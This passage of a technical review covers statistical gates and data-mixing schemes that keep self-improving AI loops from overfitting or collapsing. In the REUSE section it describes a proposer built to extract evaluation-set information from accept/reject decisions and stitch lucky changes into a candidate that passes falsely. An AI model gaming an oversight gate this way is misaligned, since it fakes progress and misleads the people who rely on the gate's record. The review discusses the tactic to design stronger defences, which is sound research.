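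The finished harnesses support this reading. Meta-Harness, an earlier method, built a harness that scored 93.0 on the evolution tasks and 40.6 on unseen benchmarks. It had added 730 words of instructions that restated Harvey LAB's grading scheme without naming any task. TTHE, another earlier method, added about 8,500 words, including two blocks that applied only to marked-up versions of documents. Its harness scored 38.0 on unseen benchmarks, below the starting harness. RRSI accepted four of the 32 edits it tested. These edits make the agent recheck how fully it has covered the task and look for specific faults in the file it has written, such as a figure from the source documents that is missing from the output.

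The ablations remove the rules only in groups, so they can't show whether, for example, the edit budget mattered more than the forced exploration. Xia and colleagues also report no repeat runs of the ablations. Combining the intervals for the three unseen benchmarks gives a margin of roughly ±1.5 points on their average. If comparisons between versions are about as uncertain, RRSI's 3.3-point lead over unregularized evolution is well outside the margin, while the 1.7-point loss from removing the limits on proposals is barely outside it.

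RRSI's harness used 36% fewer tokens than the unregularized one (30% according to the abstract) but 55% more than the starting harness. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain came from extra computation. Unlike Ding and colleagues in their attribution study, they didn't give the starting harness the same number of tokens, so the size of that part is unknown.

They also tested whether the results depend on one model. A separate coding search with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the agent raised Terminal-Bench from 64.6 to 78.7 and SWE-bench Verified from 76.8 to 79.0. When they gave the resulting harness to a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, its Terminal-Bench score rose from 11.2 to 14.6. This gain of about three tasks in 89 is modest evidence that the edits help other models. It doesn't show whether they help on other tasks, because the search had used the same ones.

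### Limiting what the loop can ever become

RRSI restricts how the search moves but not where it can end up. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) argue that a general guarantee of learning requires limiting where the search can end up. They measure the capacity of a family of predictors by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples the family can label in every possible way. If a family can do this for 20 examples, some predictor in it will fit those 20 whatever their labels are, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the predictor will do well on new examples.

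Their theorem covers the union of all the predictors that a system's own rules for modifying itself could lead to. The system can learn this family if and only if the union has finite VC dimension. "Learn" means that the system can come within any chosen margin of the family's best predictor, with any chosen probability below 1, from a finite number of examples that is the same for every distribution of the data. Limiting the VC dimension of each version separately isn't enough. For example, one fixed table of answers is a single predictor with a VC dimension of zero, but the set of all such tables can fit anything.

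The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from one unchanging distribution and that each prediction is either right or wrong. It applies to one kind of self-modification at a time, unless a joint limit covers them all, and it accounts for the number of examples but not computing time.

Wang and colleagues turn this into an acceptance rule with two conditions:

- The candidate's error on n validation examples must be lower than the incumbent's by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is a margin set in advance.
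- The candidate's family of predictors must lie inside a fixed family whose VC dimension is at most K, chosen before anyone looks at the validation data.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the validation error of every predictor in the fixed family is within ε of its true error, where ε is proportional to √((K + log(1/δ))/n). The incumbent's measured error may be too high by up to ε and the candidate's too low by up to ε, so subtracting 2ε from the measured improvement leaves a true improvement of at least τ. The system can reuse the same validation data in every round because the bound covers the whole family at once. The guarantee fails if the system can weaken the gate, so the gate must stay fixed or have equivalent protection.

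The rule is very hard to satisfy when a loop has few tasks. Suppose K is 10, δ is 5% and the constant of proportionality is 1. With 100 validation tasks, ε is 0.36, so a candidate would have to improve by more than 72 points. With 10,000 tasks, it would still have to improve by more than 7 points, while RRSI's noise band in the coding run was 1.7 points.

Real harnesses also have a capacity far larger than 10. Any limit on length makes the number of possible harnesses finite, which meets the theorem's condition. But a text of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allows a VC dimension of up to about 16,600. Wang and colleagues accept that large models often generalize much better than such bounds predict, and they leave open how to measure the capacity of a system with many interacting parts.

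The two approaches also address different failures. The two-part rule protects performance on new tasks from the same distribution. In the office experiment, regularized and unregularized harnesses scored nearly the same on such tasks. The rule does not protect performance when the benchmark changes, which is where RRSI helped.

### Protecting particular successes

RRSI's floor applies to an average, so a candidate can pass while breaking tasks that used to work, as long as it fixes enough others. *RSIV-Harness* (Lu, Zhang et al., 2026) adds a check for this to a loop that improves an agent for finding data in a collection of databases and charting it. On 48 validation tasks, a candidate may score at most a set fraction below the best version. It may also fail at most a set number of previously solved tasks, sampled from a stored record. If it passes both checks, the loop keeps it and adds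 its successes to the record. If repeated revisions fail, the loop restores the best version and sends the proposer feedback on what went wrong.

Lu and colleagues' measured results are more useful than their proof that the best validation score never falls, which is true of any running maximum, even one over random candidates. After one round with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the share of programs that ran successfully on 96 test tasks rose from 65.0% to 93.0%, compared with 83.3% after a round without the stability rules. In their ablation, the starting harness scores 51.4% instead of 65.0%, but all five other measures are unchanged, so one of the two figures is probably a mistake.

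Each version was run for one round with no repeats, so chance could account for some of the difference. A single round also can't show whether restoring earlier versions keeps errors from building up over many rounds, which is its main purpose.

### Harder tasks, longer runs and changing models

Xia and colleagues showed that their harnesses transfer to other benchmarks but didn't test whether gains on easy tasks carry over to harder ones. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three other harness methods on six games. Scores rose in 16 of the 18 combinations of method and game on new instances of the same game, in 14 on harder instances, and in only 9 on a different game that relied mainly on the same ability.

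RRSI also depends on settings that people choose. Xia and colleagues say they fixed these settings before each run and didn't search for better values. But they also describe setting the cost allowances so that the best candidate from the opening rounds would pass and a marginal one would fail, which means early results influenced the rule. They report no runs with other values, so it is unclear how much the choice matters.

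The runs were short for a method meant to control accumulated error. The office search accepted four edits in 20 rounds, which is little evidence of how the method would work on a harness with hundreds of accepted edits. A longer run would also reuse the same finite set of tasks more often. The edit budget depends on knowing T, the length of the run. In a loop with no planned end, developers could hold the budget at one edit, but that would block changes that only work together. They could instead restart the schedule, but that would loosen the limit again, much as resetting a reference model does.

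Both RRSI and RSIV-Harness freeze the model's weights while the harness evolves. If the weights changed too, RRSI's noise band and its record of failed ideas could go out of date, since an instruction that confused the old model might help the new one. Neither method includes a rule for retesting rejected edits after such a change.

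## Holdout sets and statistical tests for accepting a change

A holdout becomes less reliable when its results reach the proposer, because later candidates can then fit the quirks of the hidden tasks. But if a developer ran a thousand candidates on the same tasks and deleted every result unread, the thousandth measurement would be as trustworthy as the first.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) turned this principle into a bound by counting possible messages, as Bertran and colleagues did to get their limit for short strategies. If everything the proposer has learned from the holdout fits into k bits, its next candidate is at most 2^k times as likely to get a misleading score as a candidate fixed in advance.

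If a candidate is fixed before it is tested on a holdout of 2,000 tasks, the probability that its score differs from its population score by more than 5 percentage points is at most 2·exp(−2 × 2,000 × 0.05²), or about 1 in 11,000. Each accept-or-reject decision released from the holdout reveals one bit and doubles this bound for the next candidate. The holdout can therefore release nine decisions while keeping the probability below 5%, but it can't release even one exact score, which has 2,001 possible values. With 10,000 tasks, it can release 66 decisions or five exact scores. A log of which tasks a candidate failed can reveal one bit per task.

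These allowances assume a worst-case proposer, and Bertran and colleagues' experiments suggest that ordinary searches extract much less information. The allowances also treat every sequence of decisions as possible, although a long run of rejections carries little information. A hundred decisions have 2^100 possible sequences, but only 166,751 of them contain three or fewer acceptances. If the gate stops after three acceptances, the whole record can be encoded in about 17 bits.

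### Thresholdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues' best-known method for reusing a holdout is Thresholdout. An analyst may study a training set freely but can reach the holdout only through the algorithm, which has a threshold and a budget:

1. The analyst submits a function that gives each example a value between 0 and 1, such as whether a model answers it correctly.
2. The algorithm compares the function's average on the training set with its average on the holdout.
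3. If the difference is below the threshold, the algorithm confirms that the averages are close and reveals nothing else.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, the algorithm returns the holdout average plus random noise and deducts one from the budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is a 4-point gap between the training and holdout scores. If a model scores 81% on the training set and 80% on the holdout, the analyst gets a confirmation. If it scores 90% and 80%, the analyst gets the holdout score with noise added, such as 80.6%. The threshold is also noisy, so the analyst can't work out the exact holdout average by testing values just above and below the threshold.

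The noise makes the algorithm differentially private, which means swapping one holdout example for another barely changes the probability of any answer. The answers therefore can't depend much on the quirks of any single example. This protection weakens gradually but doesn't disappear when each question depends on earlier answers.

If the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, the answers are provably very likely to stay accurate however the analyst chooses the questions. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of examples, n, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than n².

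In a self-improving loop, the development tasks the proposer sees would serve as the training set. Thresholdout would use little of its budget as long as gains on those tasks were real. A loop like Gao and colleagues' 20-example stress test, where most of the measured gain was false, would quickly exhaust the budget.

Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder as a defence against leaderboard attacks. It reports a new score only when a submission beats the best earlier one by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the earlier score. In their attack with random guesses on 1,000 yes-or-no items, suppose the starting score is 50% and the margin is 5 points. Fewer than one random submission in a thousand would raise the reported score, and the next would have to reach about 60%. The attacker could no longer collect the hundreds of submissions scoring slightly above 50% that the majority vote needs.

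The margin does more harm in a loop than in a competition. A competitor who improves by 2 points can keep the improvement, add others and submit again when the total exceeds the 5-point margin. A loop that discards every rejected candidate loses every such 2-point gain.

### Lower bounds on reuse

There is also a proven limit on how much a holdout set can be reused. Dwork and colleagues cite results by Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman, and by Thomas Steinke and Ullman, about questions that ask for an average over the whole population. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about n² such questions from n examples if an adversary who knows the true distribution chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. For 100 tasks, the limit is 10,000 questions, up to a constant factor.

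Thresholdout can answer exponentially many questions without contradicting these results because the training set already gives the right answer to most of them. Only questions for which the training set gives a wrong answer count against the budget, and the number of such questions has the same n² limit.

The lower bounds rule out a remedy that needs few resources and works against every proposer. They are a poor guide to how fast an ordinary loop overfits its holdout, since a language model rewriting a prompt has no access to the true distribution and its rewrites usually aren't aimed at defeating the test.

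### Testing one candidate by betting

Even without reuse, a gate needs a way to distinguish a real gain from chance. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) does this with an imaginary bet. The gate runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks and ignores those on which both succeed or both fail. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half its current wealth on the candidate in each remaining task. A win for the candidate multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. The gate accepts the candidate if the wealth reaches 20 and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

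If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, so the expected wealth never exceeds 1. By Ville's inequality, the wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The gate can therefore check the wealth after every task and stop as soon as it reaches 20, without raising its 5% error rate. Checking a standard significance test this way would raise its error rate above the stated level.

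Eight straight wins are enough to accept a change, because they bring the wealth to 1.5⁸ = 25.6, above the threshold of 20. One early loss raises the requirement to ten wins. The harmful programming harness that passed Gao and colleagues' greedy gate had raised four scores and lowered two. Counted as wins and losses, those results give a wealth of 1.5⁴ × 0.5² = 1.27, well below the threshold.

ZayxShawn tested the PACE gate on small Qwen2.5 models answering school mathematics questions, while another model rewrote their prompts. The gate reused 40 questions, and its decisions were audited on 120 others. In one set of runs, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction. A greedy gate accepted about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% brought no improvement, while PACE accepted only the removal of the harmful instruction. A paired test on a fixed number of questions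 did equally well here, so comparing both systems on the same questions and demanding strong evidence probably mattered more than PACE's betting method. Unlike the fixed-size test, PACE could stop early, and it used about 18% fewer evaluations than the greedy gate.

In another set of runs, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied at random. The greedy gate accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and one model lost 4.9 points. PACE accepted almost no changes. However, its caution leads to smaller improvements when the real gains available are modest. With a milder harmful instruction, PACE gained 14 points and the greedy gate gained 18.

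PACE limits the chance of a false promotion for each candidate but not for the whole run, so a hundred useless candidates could still produce up to five false promotions on average. Its theorem also doesn't cover candidates that the proposer has adapted to the reused questions, which ZayxShawn treats as an empirical matter.

### Controlling errors over a whole run

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the probability of even one false promotion in an entire run. Its framework, SGM, replaces the Gödel machine's proof of improvement with a statistical test and divides a fixed error budget among the tests. One option gives test k a share of 1/(k(k+1)), so the shares never add up to more than 1, however long the run lasts. With a total budget of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the tenth 0.045% and the hundredth 0.0005%.

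The loop must reserve each test's share of the budget before any results are available. A failed or interrupted test still uses up its share, because otherwise a restart would restore the budget. The proposer must also have no way to change the evaluator, the test data or the record of how much budget has been used.

Each test needs evidence that remains valid after the proposer has adapted to earlier results, such as freshly drawn tasks. Wu and colleagues also allow new random draws from a fixed pool, but the certificate then covers only performance on that pool, so a candidate that has memorized the pool could validly pass. Similarly, in loops that train weights, a certificate for one trained model doesn't cover the training recipe, which might produce a worse model on another random run.

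Testing each change on fresh data takes a large number of tasks. Suppose the tenth test should have an 80% chance of accepting a true gain of 2 points. About 82,000 tasks are enough for the simplest test that Wu and colleagues analyse. A test that uses only the tasks on which the two systems differ would need a set of roughly 4,000 if they differ on 10% of tasks. Both numbers are far larger than most harness benchmarks, and the loop needs a new set for every test.

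### How REUSE counts decision histories

A loop without enough fresh tasks could hide the scores from the proposer and return only the gate's decisions, but Sun and colleagues show that the decisions can also leak information about the evaluation set. They construct a proposer whose candidates each combine a small real improvement with an irrelevant change. The proposer sizes the real improvement so that a candidate passes only if the irrelevant change happens to raise the score on the evaluation set. Each acceptance therefore identifies a lucky change. After collecting enough of them, the proposer submits a candidate that combines all the lucky changes with no real improvement, and it passes because their chance gains add up.

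Sun and colleagues prove that, to stop such a proposer, a broad class of gates that accept any result above a threshold must require more evidence as the number of past promotions grows. Their proof uses graded scores, so it doesn't establish this for every gate with pass-or-fail tasks.

With their own gate, REUSE, the proposer learns only which candidate won, if any. For any fixed history of decisions, the next candidates depend only on that history and the proposer's development data and random choices. The evaluation set has no other influence on them, so a standard test of these candidates is valid. Since nobody knows in advance which history will occur, REUSE divides its error budget among all possible histories.

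Suppose a run has an overall error level α and K candidates per round. In round t, after p promotions, the budget for testing one candidate is

δ = α / [ t(t+1) · (p+1)(p+2) · C(t−1, p) · K^(p+1) ]

where C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the earlier rounds had promotions. The first two factors spread the budget over rounds and promotion counts. The others count histories and candidates.

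Suppose α = 0.05, each round has eight candidates, and the run is in round ten after two promotions. The first two factors are 110 and 12, so the budget for this point in the run is 0.05/1,320, or about 38 in a million. The two promotions could have occurred in 36 pairs of rounds, with 64 possible pairs of winning candidates, which makes 2,304 possible histories. Each history leads to eight tests, or 18,432 in all, so the budget per test is about 2 in a billion.

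REUSE uses half of that for the promotion test and half for a lower bound on the size of the gain. The promotion test counts the candidate's wins (tasks on which only the candidate succeeds) and losses (tasks on which only the incumbent does). It then computes the probability of a result at least this favourable to the candidate if a fair coin decided each of those tasks. At this point in the run, even a candidate with no losses needs 30 wins to pass.

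If the two systems differ on a share d of n tasks, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is roughly

√( 2 · d · ln(2/δ) / n )

The table uses d = 10% and eight candidates per round.

| Stage of the run | Budget per test | Fewest wins needed, with no losses | Detectable gain, 2,000 tasks | Detectable gain, 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, no promotions | 1.6 in a thousand | 11 | 2.7 points | 1.2 points |
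| Round 10, 2 promotions | 2 in a billion | 30 | 4.5 points | 2.0 points |
| Round 100, 5 promotions | 6 in 10²¹ | 69 | 6.9 points | 3.1 points |

The budget shrinks enormously, but the detectable gain grows slowly because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. Small benchmarks remain a problem because 30 wins without a loss on 100 tasks would be a 30-point gain. Using development data to choose a single candidate to submit helps somewhat. In round ten, it raises the budget to about 1 in a million and lowers the detectable gain on 2,000 tasks from 4.5 to 3.8 points.

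The guarantee holds only if the evaluation set is independent of everything that shaped the search. A public benchmark may not be independent even before the first round if its tasks were in the language model's training data. Information about the evaluation set that reaches the search through any other channel, such as an error message from the evaluation server, would also invalidate the count of histories.

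### REUSE against three simpler gates

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest on a plot of land. In each of 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model proposed up to eight changes to a small machine learning program. The gates reused an evaluation set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples. The researchers estimated the true gains on another 50,000 examples that no gate used. They ran each gate 30 times with each size of evaluation set.

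Best-of-K promoted the candidate with the largest measured gain. The "PACE-style" gate applied to each candidate a fixed-size paired test with a 5% error level, without PACE's early stopping. The "Bonferroni-style" gate divided the 5% equally among the run's 1,600 possible tests.

| Gate | Evaluation examples | True gain (points) | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
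| Best-of-K | 2,000 | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 |
| PACE-style | 2,000 | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Bonferroni-style | 2,000 | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 2,000 | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Best-of-K | 10,000 | 7.19 | 14.2 | 71 |
| PACE-style | 10,000 | 7.23 | 8.1 | 3 |
| Bonferroni-style | 10,000 | 6.90 | 6.5 | 0 |
| REUSE | 10,000 | 7.19 | 5.9 | 0 |

REUSE avoided false promotions without losing progress, but best-of-K finished with the same gain because its errors did little lasting harm. Best-of-K's worst promotion lowered performance by 0.89 points, and later rounds recovered the loss. The case for REUSE is stronger where one bad change can do lasting damage, or where someone outside the loop needs to trust the record.

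The PACE-style gate made far fewer errors than its guarantee allows. At a 5% error level, 1,600 tests could produce up to 80 false promotions per run, but the gate averaged about one false promotion every eight runs. The 5% level applies to a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent. Most bad candidates were probably worse than the incumbent, so the gate was less likely to promote them.

Unlike the other gates, REUSE also had the advantage of a proposer that first improved a draft on 20,000 development examples and submitted it only when it looked significantly better there. In later runs with this design, REUSE used the evaluation set only about four times per run. If each submission contained one candidate, the fourth test after two promotions would have had a budget of about 7 in 100,000, half of which is close to the Bonferroni-style gate's 3 in 100,000. Most of REUSE's lead at 2,000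 examples therefore probably came from submitting several edits together, when their combined gain was large enough to detect.

Two further experiments fit this explanation. In the first, a version of REUSE that tested a candidate every round made no false promotions but averaged only 1.0 promotions per run with 2,000 examples and 3.3 with 10,000. In the second, Sun and colleagues weakened the screening by cutting the development set to 500 examples and letting through any draft with a positive gain. Over ten runs with 10,000 evaluation examples, REUSE rejected all nine submissions that brought no true gain and accepted 47 that did. Without the REUSE test, the loop made six false promotions, though the final gains were similar.

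REUSE can also use the reused examples to certify a minimum total gain. With 2,000 examples, directly comparing the final system with the original certified a gain of 3.1 points on average, while the true gain was about 7.0. With 10,000 examples, it certified 5.3 of 7.2 points. Adding up a separate bound for each promotion certified only 0.9 and 2.7 points, respectively, because every bound includes its own safety margin. Neither method overstated the true gain in any of the 60 runs.

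### TRUST and the share of bad acceptances

A gate designed to prevent every false promotion can end up rejecting nearly every update. Gao and colleagues therefore designed their gate, TRUST, to limit only the expected share of accepted updates that lose at least a tolerated amount. In their main experiments, the tolerated loss was 10 points and the limit was 30%.

Like PACE, TRUST accumulates evidence by betting. This evidence is an e-value, a number whose average is at most 1 when the candidate is unacceptable, so a large value is evidence that the candidate is acceptable. TRUST bets against the claim that the candidate is at least 10 points worse, so a tie counts slightly in the candidate's favor, whereas in PACE a tie has no effect. If the gate bets half its wealth and makes no correction for reuse, a win multiplies the evidence by 1.61, a tie by 1.06 and a loss by 0.5.

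TRUST also relaxes its standard as it accepts more updates, because it permits a certain share of accepted updates to be errors. With the default allocation over 30 rounds, the error level starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each acceptance. The first acceptance therefore needs an e-value of 100. After four acceptances, the requirement falls to 20, the same as PACE's. A language model can shift more of the error budget to candidates that look promising, and the guarantee holds even if the model is wrong about them.

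Gao and colleagues compared five gates on three benchmarks with two language models. They ran each gate five times for each of the six combinations of benchmark and model, and the table averages the results over those combinations. Each round used up to 40 tasks from a pool of 200. In the middle column, any accepted update that failed to improve the test score counts as an error, even if it lost much less than 10 points.

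| Gate | Final gain (points) | Accepted updates that were not improvements | Improving candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 50.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.11% | 8.4% |
| SGM with a Hoeffding bound | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| SGM with a Bernstein bound | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14.3% |

TRUST cut the share of bad acceptances from 45.59% to 2.78% and finished slightly ahead of the greedy gate on average, though the greedy gate gained more in two of the six settings. The greedy gate's main weakness was its drops in performance along the way, with the largest averaging 5.0 points, compared with 0.05 for TRUST. PACE had even fewer bad acceptances than TRUST but accepted fewer good candidates and gained less in every setting.

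The SGM gates failed because 40 tasks were too few. The gate with the usual Hoeffding bound required a measured gain of more than 32 points in the first round and 47 by the tenth. It accepted three updates in 30 runs, and the Bernstein version accepted none.

TRUST's guarantee is much weaker than these results. It permits an average of 30% of accepted updates to lose 10 points or more, and it puts no limit on smaller losses. Ten accepted updates that each lost 5 points would lower the score by 50 points without any of them counting as a violation. RRSI's noise band avoids this cumulative loss because it measures losses from the best score so far.

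The guarantee also assumes a known limit on how much reuse inflates scores. Gao and colleagues set this limit at 0.01 on a rescaled score, equivalent to a 2-point difference between candidate and incumbent, but give no way to find the right value from data. Reuse inflated scores by far more than this limit in their 20-example stress test, so the assumption could easily fail when the proposer gets detailed feedback on few tasks. When they varied the correction for reuse in one of the six settings, bad acceptances fell from 23.33% with no correction to 10% at 0.01 and zero at 0.03, but the gain was highest at 0.01.

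| Gate | What it limits | How it deals with reuse |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | Chance of accepting a given candidate that is no better | Leaves it outside the theorem |
| SGM | Chance of any false promotion in the run | Requires fresh or otherwise valid evidence for each test |
| REUSE | Chance of any false promotion in the run | Returns only decisions and counts every possible history |
| TRUST | Expected share of accepted updates with an unacceptable loss | Assumes a limit on the inflation of scores |

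The choice of gate depends largely on how many tasks a loop has and the feedback its proposer requires. REUSE suits a loop with thousands of hidden tasks and a separate development set that provides enough feedback. TRUST can work with a few hundred tasks and lets the proposer learn from validation results, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the assumed limit. With a few dozen tasks, none of these gates can reliably detect a gain of a few points.

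### Changed tasks and wrong targets

All these gates protect an average score on tasks from one distribution, under one scoring rule. If people start bringing different tasks to the system, the guarantee no longer applies, even if every accepted change was a real improvement on the old ones.

*Beneath the Surface* (2026) evolved agents with four methods on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and then tested them on DeepSWE, a different coding benchmark. With one starting harness, the original agent averaged 23.5%, and all four evolved agents scored lower, between 21.1% and 23.2%. With another, the original scored 45.1% and the evolved agents scored between 43.0% and 48.2%. A holdout from Terminal-Bench couldn't have shown which changes would help on DeepSWE. The held-out tasks in Xia and colleagues' office experiment had the same limitation.

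The score may also be the wrong target. Chen and colleagues point out that, in classifying self-improvement research, they take each system's objective as given and don't record whether it is still the right one. Adding test tasks can't show whether the objective is right, but a second measurement can sometimes give a reason to ask.

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He et al., 2026) describes a loop that detected such a disagreement. The Amazon team had AI agents train a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model for a public logic-puzzle competition. In every round, one agent ran the same human-checked setup to measure noise, while seven others tried different changes to its training data or method. A coordinating agent then read the results and wrote the search plan for the next round.

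| Round | Development score | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The two scores rose together until round three, when agents found ways to improve on equation puzzles, the weakest category. Development accuracy on those puzzles rose from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard score barely moved. When an agent gave the category less weight in training, its development score fell but the leaderboard score didn't. The coordinating agent then stopped asking for higher development scores and asked for changes that might lower them while raising the leaderboard score. The final model ranked eighth of roughly 4,000 entries, one point behind the leader.

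People helped bring about the change of plan that Shi and colleagues present as a discovery by the loop. They had given the coordinating agent fixed instructions to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to use the gap between the scores as a warning. A loop with only the development score would have recorded round three as its most successful.

The evidence comes from one unrepeated campaign, and the last leaderboard gain was a single point. The loop also read the leaderboard every round, so that score was a reused holdout, although four rounds left little opportunity to overfit it. The development score may not have been a wrong target, either. Shi and colleagues describe their feedback as coming from the same distribution as the objective. If so, the gap in round three would be ordinary overfitting, which fresh development puzzles could have exposed. If the competition's puzzles are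 a poor measure of useful reasoning, both scores could rise together without revealing it.

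## Mixing outside data into each training round

A gate can reject a bad update, but it adds no new information. Outside data can pull the next model back towards the intended distribution and supply information that the current model lacks. How well this works depends on how much outside data each round contains and on what happens to the data from earlier rounds.

### Replace, accumulate or refresh

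Researchers study three main regimes. In the replace regime, each model trains only on samples from its predecessor. In the accumulate regime, each round adds a synthetic batch to the original real data and all earlier synthetic batches. In the refresh regime, each round mixes newly collected real data with synthetic data from the latest model. The names vary between papers. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) calls replacing "discard" and accumulating "augment", while *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) uses "augmentation" for mixtures that drop the older synthetic batches.

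A small example shows how the regimes differ. Suppose each model only has to estimate the mean of a bell curve whose variance σ² is known, and every batch has n samples. The first model averages n real samples, so its expected squared error is σ²/n. Under replacement, each round adds another σ²/n, because the next model averages n samples scattered around the previous model's mean. Under accumulation, the batch added in round t is only 1/(t+1) of the data, so it adds σ²/n divided by (t+1)². The total error then approaches

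σ²/n · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = σ²/n · π²/6

or 1.64 times the first model's error. The table compares this with other arrangements, taking the first model's error as 1.

| Training data in each round | Error after 20 rounds | Error in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic batch only (replace) | 21 | grows without limit |
| Original real batch and all synthetic batches (accumulate) | 1.60 | 1.64 |
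| Original real batch and latest synthetic batch | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| New real batch and latest synthetic batch (refresh) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Every real batch collected so far, no synthetic data | 0.05 | 0 |

Only the last two arrangements end up better than the first model, because only they receive new real data. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026) prove a general version of this in *From Collapse to Improvement*. If the later data contain no fresh information about the true distribution, some estimate based on the original data alone is at least as good as any estimate based on the later data. Retained original data don't count as fresh information.

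The third row is the arrangement that Quentin Bertrand and colleagues analysed in one of the first stability results. They showed that the loop avoids collapse if the synthetic share is small enough, though their proof applies only to model weights near a good solution. Gerstgrasser and colleagues later showed that when data accumulates, the expected test error in a regression problem stays bounded however many rounds the loop runs. Their experiments with language models and image generators were consistent with this. However, as He and colleagues point out, accumulation still produces a worse final model than training on the real data alone.

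### Grounding schedules

Now set sampling noise aside. In Zenil and colleagues' population model, each new model is a mixture of the real distribution, with share αₜ in round t, and the current model. Each round multiplies the model's difference from the real distribution by 1 − αₜ. After T rounds, the share of the original error that remains is

(1 − α₁) · (1 − α₂) · … · (1 − α_T)

| Outside share in round t | Error left after 20 rounds | After 100 rounds | Eventually |
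|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 10% | 12% | 0.003% | 0 |
| 1/(t+1) | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0 |
| 1/(t+1)² | 52% | 50.5% | 50% |

For the second schedule, the product is ½ · ⅔ · ¾ and so on, which cancels to 1/(T+1). For the third, it is (T+2)/(2(T+1)), which never falls below a half. Both schedules shrink towards zero, but only the second drives the whole error to zero as T grows.

Zenil and colleagues show that, as long as no round uses only outside data, the error disappears if and only if the fractions of outside data across all rounds add up to infinity. The sum ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … is infinite, while ¼ + 1/9 + 1/16 + … is about 0.64. The fraction can therefore fall to zero without causing collapse, and the current version of their paper presents this as a correction to the stronger claim that it must always stay above some minimum.

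A schedule whose fraction of outside data shrinks toward zero can still use a lot of outside data. The second schedule starts at 50% and stays at or above 10% for nine rounds. If every round is the same size, it uses about a third more outside data over 20 rounds than the constant schedule, whose running total overtakes it in round 31.

The population model also assumes that each model copies its training mixture perfectly. If every model instead adds a small push b in one direction, as happens when a system favours likely words, the error after each round is (1 − α) times the sum of the previous error and b. With a constant 10% of outside data, the error levels off at 9b. With the schedule 1/(t+1), the error after T rounds is b·T/2, which is 10b after 20 rounds and 50b after 100. The fraction of outside data therefore can't shrink to zero if the error is to stay bounded when the bias recurs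 in every round.

As in the one-variable model, the pull toward the outside data also limits useful changes. If outside data makes up a constant 10% of each round's training data, real improvements of g per round add up to no more than 9g.

### What finite samples change

Bakshi and Chakraborty worked out the exact effect of sampling noise for a simple language model that predicts the next word by counting. Each round draws n samples from the mixture, and the model trains on them without knowing which are real. If R₀ is the first model's expected squared error, the error in the long run is

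R₀ / (1 − ((n−1)/n) · (1 − α)²)

With 100 samples per round and no outside data, this error is 100 times the first model's. It is 34 times with 1% outside data, 5 times with 10% and 1.3 times with 50%. Apart from the first, these figures are close to those for a pull of the same strength in the one-variable model, because outside data acts as the pull. Larger samples hardly change the ratio as long as there is some outside data. With 10,000 samples and 10% outside data, the ratio is 5.3, but the first model's error is a hundred times smaller than with 100 samples.

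The formula also gives how many samples later rounds need to keep the long-run error at the first model's level. If the first model trained on 100 real samples and later rounds use 10% outside data, each later round needs about 520 samples, 52 of them real. A model trained on only the 52 real samples would have almost twice the error. The synthetic samples help because they pass on what the previous model learned from real data that the loop no longer has.

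If the outside share shrinks towards zero, the number of samples has to grow. Zenil and colleagues find that, to remove all the error, it is enough that the outside shares add up to infinity over the rounds and the expected number of outside samples per round grows without limit. Under one schedule that qualifies, the outside share has fallen to 1% by the time a round has 10,000 samples, but the number of outside samples has reached 100 and is still rising. Bakshi and Chakraborty's simulations show the same pattern. When the real share in round t fell as 1/t² and the sample size grew as t³, the number of real samples grew in proportion to t, and the loop ended with a lower error than the first model.

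They also trained a small GPT-2 model on film plots from Wikipedia, ten times in each setting. Training only on synthetic plots made the model far worse at predicting plots it hadn't seen. Keeping the original plots or adding new ones prevented most of the damage. The experiment can't show which mixture is best, because its description is inconsistent about whether the share of real data in one mixture was 75% or 25%, and about whether another mixture improved.

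No one has established a minimum share of human data that applies to all models. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) derives guarantees for training on a mixture of human and synthetic data but describes the exact minimum ratio as an open question. It also shows that an earlier lower bound can become meaningless when the number of possible outcomes is very large, as it is for text.

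### Weighting real data more heavily

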